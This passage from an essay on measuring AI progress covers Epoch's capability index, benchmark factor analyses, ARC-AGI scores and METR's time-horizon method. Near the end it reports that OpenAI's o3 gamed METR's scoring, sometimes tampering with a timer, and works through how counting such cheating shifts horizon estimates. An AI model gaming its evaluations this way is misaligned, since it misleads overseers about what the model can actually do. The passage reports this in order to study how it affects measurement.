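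Each model has one capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50 per cent on it, one at 150 should score 73 per cent and one at 160 should score 88 per cent. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 170, the model at 150 should score 12 per cent. Because all the scores are fitted together, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

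On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is much steadier than progress on ARC-AGI-3, partly because the index combines many benchmarks, so some are always in the range where scores are rising.

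Statistical studies also find a strong common element in benchmark scores. In *metabench*, Kipnis and colleagues (2025) analysed the scores of more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. A single factor correlated with the total score at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect.

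Greg Burnham of Epoch AI did a similar analysis of newer benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He found one general component and a smaller second one, which he named after Anthropic's Claude models. Claude models tended to be better than others of the same general capability at long tasks involving software tools, and worse at vision and mathematics.

A common factor is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Chollet pointed out that if we tested people on running, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, and we could extract a general factor of physical fitness. But that factor would describe the tests we chose and the people we tested, so it would not show that a very fit person could cope with any physical task in any environment.

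The models sampled also range from weak to strong. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are usually trained with more computation and data, which improves many abilities at once. Two abilities can therefore improve together for years even if neither depends on the other, and the correlation may weaken when developers concentrate on one of them.

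The ARC results show how uneven models can be even on three tests with the same purpose. These figures are from ARC Prize:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

If one number determined every score, the models would rank in the same order on every test. GPT-5.6 tied with Opus 5 on the first version and beat it on the second, but got only about a quarter of Opus 5's score on the third. Some of that difference probably comes from the harness, as OpenAI argued. The index treats occasional reversals as noise, but the first two columns would have badly misled someone choosing a model for unfamiliar interactive problems.

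The low score also puzzled OpenAI. It credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in the mathematics of networks, yet the model failed at small puzzle games that ordinary people could play.

### The missing human point

Even a perfect index of models would not show when machines will reach human level. Epoch set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no score for people. Like temperatures in Celsius, the scores have no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that Astra is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. A forecaster could still subtract a model's score from the human score and divide the difference by 14 points a year, but would first need to know the human score.

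Giving people the same benchmarks would not necessarily produce a single human score on the index. In March 2026 ordinary people were far ahead of every model on ARC-AGI-3, which would put them above the top of the index. But most adults would score zero on the hardest research problems in mathematics, which would put them well below today's models. If ARC-AGI-3 placed an adult at 170 and a mathematics benchmark placed the same adult at 120, Astra would have been about three months short of human level in September 2026 by the first figure, while even GPT-4 would have been past it by the second. The formula for the index assumes that anyone who fails an easy benchmark will also fail a hard one. People do not fit that pattern because what is easy for a model is often hard for a person.

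*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from human cognition, which it divides into ten abilities based on a leading psychological theory. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100 per cent represents the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

Unlike Epoch's scale, this one marks a human level, so the trend can be used to estimate when models would reach it. The score rose 30 points in 29 months, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take about 42 more months, until early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If that ability stayed at zero while the other nine improved, the total would stop at 90 per cent, short of the human level.

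### Task length and the return of extrapolation

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the time for some of them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

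Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this trend continued, then between late 2028 and early 2031 models would reach an even chance of completing tasks that take a month of human work (167 hours).

Moravec's calculation had the same structure but used processing power instead of task length. METR's version is a clear improvement because it measures what models can do rather than what their hardware might allow. But the forecaster chose a month as the target, and it does not mark where people fall on the scale. Many human projects take years, and people fail at many tasks that others complete in an hour.

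*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By the spring, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. A horizon of one work-month (167 hours) is about 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. The same METR data give a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, so the month-long horizon would be reached about 22, 15 or 10 months after the 16-hour one. Each rate fits some part of the record, and the forecaster has to decide which part the future will resemble.

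The horizon also depends on the choice of 50 per cent as the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures fit a simple curve in which the odds of success equal the 50 per cent horizon divided by the length of the task. On that curve, a model with a one-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on a four-hour task. It reaches 99 per cent reliability only on tasks that a person can do in about 36 seconds or less.

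Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore takes two doublings, or six to thirteen months at the rates above. Reaching 99 per cent takes more than six and a half doublings, or about one and a half to three and a half years. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough when failure does little harm and is easy to notice, as with a program that either runs or does not. An employer who wanted a machine to handle payroll would need a forecast based on a higher success rate.

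The method also has too few long tasks. METR's January 2026 revision raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to only 31, and by May METR considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable. On the simple curve, a few more successes on long tasks can more than double the estimate. If a model attempts 30 tasks that each take a person 16 hours and completes 24, its odds of success are 4 to 1 and its horizon is 64 hours. If it completes 27, the odds are 9 to 1 and the horizon is 144 hours. One more success would raise the horizon to 224 hours.

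Cheating can account for those three tasks. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts at one group of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, o3 sometimes tampered with the timer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. Suppose the model in the example completes 24 tasks honestly and passes three more by cheating. Its horizon is 64 hours if METR counts those three as failures, 144 hours if it counts them as successes, and 128 hours if it leaves them out.

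None of these choices is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, since a capable model may also cheat if that is the easier way to get a passing score. Timelines based on the highest and lowest figures would differ by more than one doubling, or between three and eight months. As models get better at finding flaws in a scoring system, the answer will depend more on how the people reviewing the attempts judge what happened.

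A time horizon also applies only to a particular kind of task. In July 2025, METR compared several domains and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If horizons doubled every seven months, closing a gap of that size would take about three to four years. Michie's walk to the tobacconist takes a person perhaps ten minutes, but METR's tasks all run on a computer, so doublings on them would not show when a robot could make that walk.
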